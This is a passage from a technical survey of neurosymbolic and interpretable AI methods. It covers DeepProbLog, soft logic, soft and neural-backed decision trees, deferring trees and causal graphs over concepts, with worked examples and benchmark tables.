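| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The answer 3 has four proofs:

| Proof | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 |
| 1 + 2 | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.560 |
| 2 + 1 | 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 |
| 3 + 0 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

An image shows only one digit, so these proofs can't overlap, and the probability of 3 is the sum of their probabilities, 0.576. Each proof is also a possible explanation of the answer. "The first digit is 1 and the second is 2" accounts for 97% of the total. Multiplying the probabilities of the two readings assumes that the readings are independent.

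Manhaeve and colleagues trained the network on pairs of images labelled only with their sum. If the label is 3, the gradient for reading the first image as 1 is 0.70, the network's probability that the second image is a 2. The gradient for reading it as 0 is only 0.15, so training pushes the network mainly towards reading the first image as 1. An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so all four proofs count equally and the label only rules out digits above 3. Sums of 0 and 18 are more informative because each has only one proof, 0 + 0 and 9 + 9 respectively. Once the network recognises zeros, the sum identifies any digit paired with a zero. But the network can still get sums right while misreading the digits.

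The system learned faster and ended up more accurate than two plain networks that chose directly among the 19 possible sums. Accuracy alone is no longer a strong reason to use it, since Chen and colleagues' plain network did about as well as their hybrid on the same task. Its more lasting advantage is that the trained network can be reused. After training on single digits, Manhaeve and colleagues changed a few lines of the program, and the system could add three-digit numbers with the same network, which a plain network with 19 outputs can't do.

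The logic program can also contain unknown probabilities. In one task, a coin toss and the colours of balls drawn from two urns determine whether a player wins. From 256 games, DeepProbLog learned to recognise the coin's sides and the balls' colours, and estimated the coin's bias and the mix of balls in each urn. A reader can inspect these estimates as ordinary probabilities.

Other methods use rules only as a penalty during training. One of them, semantic loss, is limited to rules about a fixed set of facts, according to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), whereas a DeepProbLog rule can apply to any object. Using rules only as a penalty also leaves none in the trained model to read. Marra, Genevès and colleagues point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that keeping the rules in the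 model lets people inspect how those rules led to each prediction.

### The cost of grounding

The rule "friends of friends are friends" takes one line to write, but it involves three people, so it has 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 instances in a group of 100 and a billion in a group of 1,000. For the group of 100, there are 10,000 possible friendships, each true or false, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

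Richardson and Domingos reduce the computation by grounding only the part of the network that a query depends on. They then estimate the answer by sampling. The program repeatedly picks an unknown fact, redraws its truth value according to the current values of the facts that share a rule instance with it, and counts how often the queried fact is true.

Lifted inference avoids writing out the instances by treating interchangeable objects as a group. Suppose the only rule is that any two members of a group of 100 both smoke or both don't. The probability of a world then depends only on how many people smoke, so a program can work through 101 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Lifted inference is less useful in a hybrid, because a network that processes photographs makes the objects different from one another. Counting still works, with more bookkeeping, if the network gives each person a separate probability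 of smoking, but it generally fails if the network does the same for each pair's probability of being friends.

Even a short program can have too many proofs to list. A pair of N-digit numbers has 10²ᴺ possible readings, so adding a digit to each number multiplies the count by 100. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) searches the readings without first listing all the proofs. The method fixes one digit at a time and checks whether the remaining digits can still affect the result. In single-digit addition, if the first image is a 7, the sum can't be 3, so the method rules out all ten readings that start with 7 at once.

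The search can also stop early and report lower and upper limits on the probability. In the example above, after covering only the cases in which the first digit is 1, it has found a probability of 0.56 for the answer 3 and ruled out 0.24, so the true probability lies between 0.56 and 0.76. Scallop, an earlier system, keeps only a set number of the most probable proofs. With one proof, it would return 0.56 without indicating how much it had missed. A third system, A-NeSI, trains a second neural network to approximate the calculation.

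Valentin and colleagues compared the systems on sums of longer numbers, again training only on the sums:

| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.2% | timed out |
| DPNL, stopped early | 91.2% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 72.3% |
| A-NeSI, best version | 89.5% | 78.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

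Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point where the exact search also finished, and at four digits it cut the time per example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27. The lead over A-NeSI is less certain, because A-NeSI's developers reported 92.6% on four digits after much longer training, and Valentin and colleagues describe the gap as a difference in how quickly the systems learn. On eight digits, where every system trained longer, A-NeSI was more than 50 times faster than DPNL and its results varied far less between runs.

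Another of their results shows how much the training setup can matter. In identifying plants from three leaf features, DPNL was 80.8% accurate and DeepProbLog was 43.3% accurate. Both compute the probability of each species exactly, so the difference must come from something other than inference.

Marra and colleagues argue that the difficulty of exact inference does not mean such systems cannot scale. They cite a protein-design system that, instead of the full calculation, trains with many small ones, each predicting one part of the protein from the others. It could train on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

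Two systems from 2025 extend what rules and networks can do together. In DeepProbLog, the rules always come after the network. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (Kikaj, Marra and colleagues, 2025) also lets a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between objects, process the results of the reasoning. This makes the system more expressive, but a proof then explains only the steps before that network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Probabilistic Reasoning on Graph Data* (2025) combines graph neural networks with relational Bayesian networks, which are related to the models in the bank example.

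### Degrees of truth

Neural probabilistic soft logic, or NeuPSL, avoids counting worlds by letting a fact be partly true. Suppose a network gives "A and B are linked" a truth value of 0.9 and "B is dishonest" 0.8. The truth value of their conjunction is their sum minus 1, or zero if that is negative, so here it is 0.7. If a rule concludes from these two facts that A is dishonest, a truth value below 0.7 for "A is dishonest" incurs a penalty that grows with the shortfall. The system searches for the values that minimise the total weighted penalty. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

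Soft logic produces a degree of truth instead of a probability. If two independent facts each have probability 0.5, the probability of both is 0.25, but soft logic gives zero. Valentin and colleagues report that NeuPSL correctly judged whether a grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku 89.7% of the time on 4 × 4 grids but only 51.2% of the time on 9 × 9 grids, where guessing would give 50%. DPNL, stopped early and using a digit reader trained in advance, reached 75.7% on the larger grids.

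### Learning rules for video

People wrote the rules in all the systems above. Learning rules is harder because the number of possible rules grows quickly. *Complex Video Action Reasoning via Learnable Markov Logic Network* (Jin, Zhu and Mu, 2022) describes actions as sequences of relations between a person and objects. Its data has 25 kinds of relation, which gives 15,625 possible sequences of three, not counting the choice of objects.

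A recurrent network is trained to generate rules and receives a reward when the rules help recognise actions. A separate step learns the rules' weights. For "tidying something on the floor", the system learned the sequence "holding broom, standing on floor, looking at floor", with a weight of 1.78. Another neural network detects the relations in each frame, and the rules combine its confidence scores in the same way as soft logic.

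For rules of the form "if these relations occur, so does this action", the published formula reduces to a simple sum. Each rule for an action adds its weight, times the degree to which the video matches the rule, to the action's log-odds. However, the way scores combine can produce a weak match even from confident detections. Suppose the detector is 90% confident of the person, the object and the relation at each of the three steps. Each step scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the whole sequence scores 3 × 0.73 − 2 = 0.19. The broom rule would raise the probability of tidying from 0.50, its value when no rule matches, to only 0.58. These probabilities are useful for ranking actions, but a user shouldn't read them as frequencies.

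Jin and colleagues tested the system on Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. They measured mean average precision, which is high when videos that show an action rank above those that don't:

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| SlowFast-R50, a plain video network | 38.9% |
| X3D, the best plain network compared | 43.4% |
| Rules with detected relations | 38.4% |
| Rules on top of SlowFast-R50 | 40.1% |
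| Rules with the true relations | 62.8% |

The last row suggests that the detector limits the system more than the rules do. The comparison with plain networks is slightly uneven in both directions, because those networks had already trained on a large video collection with some of the same actions, while the detector learned from 1.7 million labelled relations. Learning the rules mattered, since precision fell to 29.8% when the researchers replaced the learned rules with the most frequent sequences.

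Jin and colleagues tested whether the weights made sense to people by asking 21 participants to rank three rules for each of 20 actions. One rule had a high weight, one a middling weight and one a low weight. Participants ranked the high-weight rule first 79% of the time, but the low-weight rule last only 56% of the time. People can therefore recognise the best rules, but a low weight is a less reliable sign that a rule will look wrong to them.

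### Relational concept bottlenecks

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the concept bottleneck to facts about several objects. An ordinary bottleneck handles one object at a time, so it can't predict the winner of rock-paper-scissors from separate photographs of two hands. The relational version starts from a template that lists which facts may matter. For the question of whether Abe is Bart's grandparent, the template pairs "Abe is a parent of u" with "u is a parent of Bart". The model tries every person as u, scores each case and takes the highest score. The answer is yes if at least one person fits both facts, and the explanation names that person, in this case Homer.

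Taking the maximum gives a shorter explanation than adding up proofs, but it can't accumulate evidence. If a link to one dishonest account gives an account a score of 0.10, links to two such accounts also give it 0.10. To flag an account because two linked accounts are dishonest, the designer would need a template that includes both, and the number of cases to check would grow with the square of the number of accounts.

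In the most readable version, a component called a deep concept reasoner builds a logical rule for each prediction. The table compares this version with a plain relational network on four of the datasets:

| Task | Measure | Plain relational network | Relational bottleneck with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Area under the curve (50% is guessing) | 100% | 98.8% |
| Research papers (Cora) | Accuracy | 76.7% | 78.3% |
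| Research papers (Citeseer) | Accuracy | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Locations of countries | Mean reciprocal rank | 91.6% | 98.3% |

The readable version lost little or nothing on these tasks. Barbiero and colleagues also tested corrections on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They added enough noise to the images to make about half of the concepts wrong, which reduced performance to guessing. Correcting the concepts restored it to 100%. Ordinary bottlenecks reached at most 60% even with every concept correct, because they still couldn't compare disks.

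The learned rules vary in quality. For countries, the model learned that if place A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. But one of its published rules for the Tower of Hanoi requires a disk to be both larger and smaller than another. No disk can satisfy that rule, so it can't correctly describe the puzzle, even though the model scored 99.99% on it. The model also uses unnamed numerical features to choose which rule to apply in each case, so a user can read the chosen rule but can't see why it was chosen.

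### When proofs and rules are still readable

Marra and colleagues regard models of this kind as interpretable by design if the reasoning has limited complexity and the network's symbols mean what people take them to mean. Readers need to follow the explanation, which can be much more complex than the program. For example, the rule for adding two numbers stays short as the numbers get longer, but a sum of 9 has 10 proofs with single-digit numbers, a sum of 99 has 100 with two-digit numbers, and a sum of 9,999 has 10,000 with four-digit numbers.

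If one proof has most of the probability, as 1 + 2 did in the example, a system could show that proof and its share of the total, even when the full list is long. The user would then know how much the explanation leaves out. If the images are so unclear that hundreds of proofs have similar probabilities, showing only the most probable one would be misleading. It would be more useful to report which digit the network could not recognize.

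The readability of an explanation based on weighted rules depends on how many rules apply to the case and whether the facts they use are known. "Two linked accounts are dishonest" is a good reason to flag an account if investigators have established it. If the model has only inferred it, the inference may rest partly on those accounts' links to the account in question, which would make the explanation circular. The bank would have to trace the reasoning back to accounts it has investigated, which may be many links away.

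## Decision trees with neural parts

A decision tree's depth limits the length of its explanations. A path through a tree of depth 8 has at most eight tests, whereas an explanation that follows links between bank accounts can be any length. To use trees on photographs and other raw input, researchers place a neural network at the splits, before the tree to supply concepts, or after it to handle difficult cases. The difficulty of learning a good tree affects all three designs.

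### Greedy and exact tree learning

The standard algorithm, CART, is greedy. It tries every available test, such as "is the sign red?", on the training examples and keeps the one that splits them into the two groups with the most uniform answers. It then does the same within each group and never revises an earlier choice.

Greedy splitting fails when only a combination of features matters. Suppose a town admits lorries only at weekends and cars only on weekdays, and all four combinations of vehicle and day are equally common. Splitting by vehicle leaves half of each group admitted, and so does splitting by day. Neither split improves the prediction by itself, so the greedy algorithm gives both the lowest score, although the two together always give the right answer. An exact search over whole trees would find them, but learning the best tree is NP-hard, so this is practical only on fairly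 small problems.

A trained network can make the search for a decision tree easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that converts a network into a tree in polynomial time by using the network's internal features as well as its outputs. The algorithm assumes that weighted sums of those features give the intermediate steps of the tree's computation.

Another option is to train the tree by gradient descent, which adjusts all the splits at once. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists this as an advantage over greedy learning. Since a yes-or-no test has no useful gradient, these trees use probabilities at their splits.

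### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built a tree whose splits work like the units of a neural network. Each split i has a filter wᵢ, with one weight for every pixel, and a bias bᵢ. The probability of going right is:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here x · wᵢ multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the split sharper. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every possible answer.

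Suppose a tree with two levels of splits distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. For one image, the probability of going right is 0.9 at the first split and 0.8 at the next. The rightmost leaf has a path probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and gives "8" a probability of 0.95. The leaf beside it has a path probability of 0.18 and gives "8" a probability of 0.10. The two leaves on the left share the remaining path probability of 0.10, and each give "8" a probability of 0.02.

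The system can take its answer from the most probable leaf, which gives 0.95, or average over all the leaves, which gives 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.70. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but explaining an average requires every filter in the tree. They chose the most probable leaf so that the explanation is just the list of filters on one path. In the example, this ignores the 28% probability assigned to the other two leaves.

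Training measures how badly each leaf's probabilities fit the target and weights the result by the probability of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σₗ Pₗ(x) × Σₖ Tₖ log Qₗₖ

Pₗ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf l, Qₗₖ is the probability of answer k at that leaf, and Tₖ is the target. The published formula has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number and is presumably a misprint. A split that sends almost every image the same way has a gradient near zero and can get stuck, so Frosst and Hinton also penalise splits that use their two branches unequally. They weaken this penalty deeper in the tree, where an uneven split may be correct.

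The targets can come from the true labels or partly from a trained network, a method called distillation. If a network gives a sloppy 3 a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, the tree learns more from those numbers than from the label "3" alone. Distillation helped on all three datasets:

| Task | Soft tree, true labels | Soft tree, distilled | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
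| Outcomes of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Printed letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks) |

Distillation closed about half of the gap to the network on digits, but only a sixth on letters. The tree makes predictions by itself at test time, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations does not apply. The path through the tree shows how the tree reached its answer, but not how the original network would have reached it.

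How much a person can learn from the path depends on the filters. A digit image has 784 pixels, so eight filters contain 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton display each filter as an image, and some are easy to understand. One split separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places that would close the open ends of a 3. In Connect Four, the first split separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

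Both tasks suit this method because each position has a stable meaning. A digit is centered in its image, and a given position on the board always refers to the same square. In a photograph, a bird can appear anywhere, so a weight on one pixel carries little information about the bird. Later designs therefore apply the splits to a deep network's features, which improves accuracy on photographs but makes the splits harder to read.

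### Forests and neural-backed trees

Deep neural decision forests, introduced in 2015, are an early example of combining decision trees with neural networks. *TUTOR* (2020) describes them as convolutional networks joined to differentiable trees whose splits are trained by back-propagation. A forest averages several trees, so no single path explains its prediction. According to *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019), these forests and Frosst and Hinton's trees have a fixed depth. Adaptive neural trees, a later design, can grow during training and compute new features at each split and branch.

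Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, instead turned the last layer of an ordinary image classifier into a tree. That layer holds one list of weights per class, and the classifier scores a class by multiplying its weights by the image's features and adding up the results. The conversion has four steps:

1. Group classes with similar weights into pairs, then group the pairs, until a single tree contains all the classes.
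2. Give each inner node the average of the weights of the classes below it.
3. For a new image, score the branches at each node and convert the scores into probabilities.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path and choose the class with the highest product.

Suppose the tree first separates animals from vehicles, and a photograph of a car gets 0.52 for "animal" and 0.48 for "vehicle". Below "animal", the probabilities are 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog. Below "vehicle", they are 0.95 for car and 0.05 for plane. A hard tree would follow only the "animal" branch and answer "cat". A soft tree multiplies the probabilities along each path, which gives 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.46 for car and 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.29 for cat, so it answers "car". But "vehicle, then car" does not fully explain this answer, because the first split favoured "animal". The user also needs to see the probabilities on the other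 paths.

Wan and colleagues then trained the network further with an added penalty for errors in the path probabilities. They compared several designs using the same type of network, ResNet18, on sets of small photographs:

| Design | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Deep neural decision forest | 94.32% | 67.18% | 44.56% |
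| Greedy tree on the network's features | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |
| Neural-backed tree, WordNet grouping | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Neural-backed tree, grouping from weights | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |

The neural-backed tree matched the plain network, while the greedy tree fell further behind as the number of classes grew. On ImageNet, with a stronger network, the neural-backed tree scored 76.60% and the plain network 77.23%. These networks are old, but the comparison still shows that using a tree as the last layer need not reduce accuracy.

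The names on the splits are less reliable. Wan and colleagues built the tree first, then used WordNet, a dictionary of nouns arranged by meaning, to name each node after the most specific category that covers all the classes below it. A node above cat and dog becomes "mammal". But the tree groups classes that the network represents similarly, so it may put birds with planes because both appear against the sky. WordNet has no category for things seen against the sky, or for shared visual properties such as the cylindrical shape of pencils and wires. Grouping the classes by WordNet from the start would give the nodes better names, but the table shows that this lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points on the two harder datasets.

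Wan and colleagues tested the node names with classes the network had never seen, such as by checking whether a turtle went to the "animal" side. The tree chose the right side more often than the plain network did, by at least 8 percentage points and by 16 for carnivores versus hoofed animals. This suggests that some nodes had learned the broader category in their names, but it does not show users which features of the turtle led to "animal".

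Prototype trees show an example at each split. A prototype is a part of an image that the network has learned to detect, such as a patch of red feathers, and an image's path through the tree depends on how closely any part of it matches. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) reports that a tree needed a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, an earlier design without a tree, and was more accurate on birds and cars. The paper describes most, but not all, of the prototypes as meaningful. Approaching the accuracy of the best uninterpretable networks required combining five trees, which gives the user five paths to read for each prediction.

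### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

In 2026, soft trees still had this trade-off between accuracy and readability. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, compared four models on 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes separated by curved, slanting boundaries:

| Model | Splits | Test accuracy |
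|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree, one feature per split | up to 15 | 57.10% |
| Greedy tree, weighted sum at each split | up to 15 | 59.75% |
| Soft tree | 63 | 90.35% |
| Neural network | not applicable | 97.80% |

Moayyedi and Yang describe the soft tree and the network as fairly similar in performance, although the tree made more than four times as many errors. They concede that both models, each with over 400 parameters, offer "little to none model interpretability". Since the input was only two numbers rather than an image's pixels, the tree was hard to interpret because it blends 64 leaves. The ordinary trees' low accuracy is probably due in part to their having far fewer splits, since a tree that tests one feature at a time needs many splits to follow a slanting boundary.

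To obtain a readable model, Moayyedi and Yang convert the soft tree into a hard one. They divide each split's weighted sum by a number called the temperature before applying σ. At a low temperature, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so replacing the soft splits with hard ones changes little. Training at a low temperature from the start works badly because the gradients are unstable. The solution is to lower the temperature gradually:

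| Temperature during training | Soft tree | After conversion to a hard tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

They then applied the method to bridge maintenance. A simulated steel girder has four numbers, the proportions of it in each of four conditions from best to worst, and every year the model chooses one of five actions, from doing nothing to replacement. Training added a penalty on the weights, which pushed many of them towards zero. After converting the soft tree, Moayyedi and Yang removed splits with negligible weights and branches that no input could reach. A tree of depth 11 shrank to a single rule:

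repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ ≤ 3.88; otherwise carry out maintenance

Here s₁ and s₂ are the proportions in the best and second-best conditions. The rule's average lifetime cost was 1,594 units, compared with 1,541 for a neural network and 1,759 for the better of two conventional methods. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs.

Even one weighted sum is easy to misread. According to Moayyedi and Yang, maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second-best. But if half of the girder is in the best condition and 30% is in the second-best, the left side of the rule is 2.66, which means repair. It would be clearer to say that s₂ hardly matters and that the rule leads to maintenance only when about 70% of the girder is in the best condition.

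The method also relies on inputs that already have names. Moayyedi and Yang note that one could put network layers in front of the tree, but a separate method would then have to explain the features those layers produce.

### Trees over predicted concepts

A design that feeds a network's predictions of named concepts into a hard tree avoids this problem. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to choose a robot's next action, such as opening a microwave, from a camera image. A language model proposes concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and the researchers review the list. A vision-language model, GPT-5.1, labels the training images, and a network learns to predict a value between 0 and 1 for each concept. The tree then learns from the predicted values, as in sequential training. It has a depth of at most 7, and each split compares one concept's value with a threshold.

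Wen and colleagues measured how much of a recorded task the system got through before its choice first differed from an expert's. They compared the tree with a weighted sum over the same concepts, and with a vision-language model that chose actions directly. All three also received information from the previous step:

| Task | Vision-language model | Weighted sum | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43.1% | 100.0% | 94.9% |
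| Heating bread | 68.0% | 79.7% | 84.6% |
| Preparing iced cola | 19.6% | 87.3% | 95.1% |
| Brewing coffee | 5.5% | 18.2% | 37.1% |

The tree did better than the weighted sum on three of the four tasks, probably because the right action often depends on a combination of facts. For example, the robot should close the open microwave door only if the bread is already inside. The coffee result is uncertain because the tree's score varied widely between training runs. The comparison also lacks a plain network trained on the same images and actions, so it cannot show how much the concepts and the tree reduce accuracy.

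Better concept labels also made the explanations shorter. When Wen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1's labels with similarity scores from CLIP, performance fell and the trees grew much larger. With GPT-5.1's labels, trees of depth 4 did well on most of the tasks and used fewer than four tests per decision on average.

One published error shows how a path can mislead. The robot chose to open the microwave when the bread was already inside. The network's value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree took the "not inside" branch. Correcting the value to 1 changed the action to closing the microwave. A user who read the path as "the bread is not inside" would misunderstand the network's output, because 0.555 leans slightly towards "inside". The tree would have taken the same branch for a value of 0.01, so the path alone doesn't show that the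 decision was close. Showing the value next to the threshold, as Wen and colleagues do, lets the user see this.

*Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision tree to define concepts for medical records, whose patterns change over the years. The researchers train a tree of depth 4 or less on the earliest data, then freeze it. Each leaf becomes a concept, defined by the tests that lead to it, such as "over 65, with low blood pressure". A network estimates the probability that a patient belongs to each leaf, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gives the prediction. As new data arrives, the network and the weights change, but the definitions of the leaves stay the same.

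On intensive-care records, Cho and colleagues trained each model on successive periods and measured how well it predicted deaths in hospital. They used the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Earlier periods | Current period |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost, which combines many trees | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.78 | 0.82 |

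The lead over XGBoost is no larger than the uncertainty in the results. Cho and colleagues also report gains on a heart disease dataset, but it has only 180 patients for training, and they required at least 50 in each leaf. The tree could therefore have at most three leaves, which is too few to test the idea.

The explanations can also be wrong. The network's most probable leaf matched the patient's actual leaf 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, the explanation gives a rule that the patient does not satisfy, such as "over 65" for someone aged 50. The system could avoid this error by running the tree to find the correct leaf. Cho and colleagues report that using the correct leaves changes performance only slightly, which suggests that the frozen tree, with regularly updated predictions at its leaves, would do nearly as well without a network.

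### Passing difficult cases to a network

A small tree can also handle the cases it classifies well and leave the rest to a black box. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train such trees to minimise:

error of the whole system + λ × share of cases deferred

Deferring a case means passing it to the black box. The researchers choose a penalty λ for deferring, which determines how much accuracy the system must gain to justify losing an explanation. The tree defers wherever the black box is more accurate when λ is zero, and defers nothing when λ is high enough.

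The simplest of their three learning methods, CART-and-convert, first grows an ordinary greedy tree. At each leaf, it then compares the penalty for using the leaf's most common answer with the penalty for deferring to the black box. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a leaf contains 100 training cases. The most common answer is wrong for 30 of them, and the black box is wrong for 8. The penalty for deferring is 8 + 0.1 × 100 = 18, which is less than 30, so the method defers all 100 cases to the black box. If the most common answer were wrong for only 12 cases, the method would use that answer, even though the black box makes fewer errors.

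The second method, PI-CART, grows the tree by favouring splits that separate regions where the black box is informative from those where it is not. The third, PI-Branches, uses an exact search for the best tree and adds a penalty for each leaf to the objective.

On a spam filter, CART-and-convert produced the following trade-off:

| Share of e-mails classified by the tree | Accuracy of the whole system |
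|---|---|
| None (black box alone) | 94.7% |
| 31% | 93.6% |
| 54% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 83.0% |

Explaining the first third of the e-mails cost about one percentage point of accuracy, while going from about half to 80% cost eight more.

Schwartz and colleagues expected CART-and-convert to be a weak baseline, but on 15 real datasets the average scores of all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. They proved a result that helps explain this. For questions with two possible answers, if the black box is equally accurate everywhere, converting a tree can raise the error above that of the best possible deferring tree by at most:

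R × (1 − 2R*)

R is the greedy tree's error when it never defers, and R* is the error of the best tree that never defers. If both are 25%, the gap is at most 12.5 percentage points, and if both are 10%, it is at most 8. The gap is limited because the more common of two answers is wrong for at most half of the cases in any leaf, which limits how much choosing better leaves could help. This limit is loose, and the differences on real data were far smaller.

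The exceptions were three synthetic problems of a kind that greedy learning handles poorly. On the hardest, exact search scored 72.5 and CART-and-convert about 52. But exact search ran out of memory on the two largest datasets, each with only about 10,000 rows. Both of the other methods also beat CART-and-convert on synthetic data in which the black box was reliable for half of the cases and no better than guessing for the rest. The feature that marked the reliable half carried no information about the answer, so an ordinary greedy tree gained nothing by splitting on it.

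Any two cases that follow the same path through such a tree get the same answer, unless the path ends in deferral. A local approximation of a network does not guarantee this. The tree also determines which cases are deferred, so a user can see why a case was deferred.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the design on the 200 bird species from earlier sections. One network predicts the 112 concepts, and the tree tests their yes-or-no values. A tree of depth 8 can have up to 256 leaves, enough for at least one per species. When the tree defers, a second network identifies the species directly from the photograph. The researchers compared this system with a concept bottleneck that predicts the species from concept probabilities, using a small neural network with about 60,000 parameters. The two were equally accurate when the tree handled 57% of the photographs and deferred 43%.

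In one example, the tree identifies a green kingfisher by itself. A belted kingfisher passes the same first four tests, but the network predicts that it has a grey back. After two more tests, the tree defers it to the second network, which identifies it correctly.

For the 57%, the user gets a complete path from concepts to species, which the bottleneck's small network cannot provide. The user gets less than the bottleneck offers for the other 43%, because the second network does not use concepts, so there are none to correct. These birds are also the hardest for the tree to classify, and a user may most want an explanation for them. The guarantee covers only the predicted concepts. If the network wrongly predicts a black bill, the path still shows how the tree reached its decision, but it describes the bird incorrectly.

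*Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits* (Landi, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) handles difficult cases with more varied tests, without using a neural network or deferring. A split can test one feature, a weighted sum of two, the distance to an example from the training data, or which of two examples is closer. For the two kinds that use examples, the algorithm also selects a small set of features to compare. It tries each kind of split at every node and greedily keeps the most informative one.

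On tabular data, these trees performed about as well as ensembles of trees while staying shallow. Each case therefore follows a short path, but some of the tests along it take more effort to understand. For example, a reader has to look up both patients to make sense of the test "closer to patient A than to patient B in age and blood pressure." The method also needs features that people can compare, so to work with photographs it would need a concept network to supply them.

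### Networks shaped by trees

Other researchers leave the prediction to a network and use trees to make that network easier to understand. In *Symbolic Branch Networks*, Rodríguez-Salas (2025) turns each path from a group of trees into one network unit, connected only to the features on that path. The main version matched or beat XGBoost on most of 28 datasets, but the conversion drops the trees' thresholds. A path that tests for "age over 60" and "blood pressure above 140" becomes a weighted sum of age and blood pressure, so a reader can tell which features the unit uses, but not which values lead to a prediction.

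Tree regularisation trains a network so that a small tree can imitate it. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) fits a tree to the network's predictions during training and penalises the network for the average length of the tree's paths. Fitting a tree provides no gradient, so a second network estimates the path length from the first network's weights. On medical tasks involving sepsis and HIV, the resulting networks were easier for people to simulate than networks trained with standard weight penalties, with no loss of accuracy.

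The network still makes the predictions, and the tree only approximates them. The penalty favours networks that a small tree can match closely, but it does not force the two to agree on every patient. A hospital could flag the patients on whom the tree and network disagree, but Rudin points out that even full agreement would not mean the tree reaches its predictions the way the network does. In Frosst and Hinton's approach, by contrast, the tree replaces the network, so its path describes the actual decision.

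A single small tree may match the network poorly across all patients. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore trains the network to resemble a different small tree in each of several contexts that people define in advance. Each tree has to match the network only within its own context, so it can stay small and still match the network more closely there, but the user has more trees to learn.

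## Causal graphs over a network's concepts

A doctor who finds "low blood pressure" on a patient's path through a decision tree may want to know whether raising the blood pressure would lower the risk of death. The tree does not show this, because low blood pressure might cause deaths or only be a sign of a disease that causes them. Several recent hybrids arrange the network's concepts in a causal graph, in which an arrow means one concept directly affects another.

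### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

A structural causal model describes how each variable gets its value. As Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, it has four parts:

- the variables of interest, such as rain and a wet road
- background variables, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained
- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from other variables and from the background
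- a probability distribution over the background variables

All the randomness comes from the background variables. Once they have values, the functions determine all the other variables. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

Suppose it rains on one day in five. On one day in ten, whatever the weather, someone washes a car, which always wets the road. Rain by itself wets the road eight times in nine. This gives the same probabilities of a wet road as before, 0.9 with rain and 0.1 without. The model can answer three kinds of question:

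| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The road is wet. How likely is it that it rained? | 0.69 |
| Doing | Someone hosed the road. How likely is it that it rained? | 0.20 |
| Imagining otherwise | It did not rain and the road is dry. How likely is it that rain would have wet it? | 0.89 |

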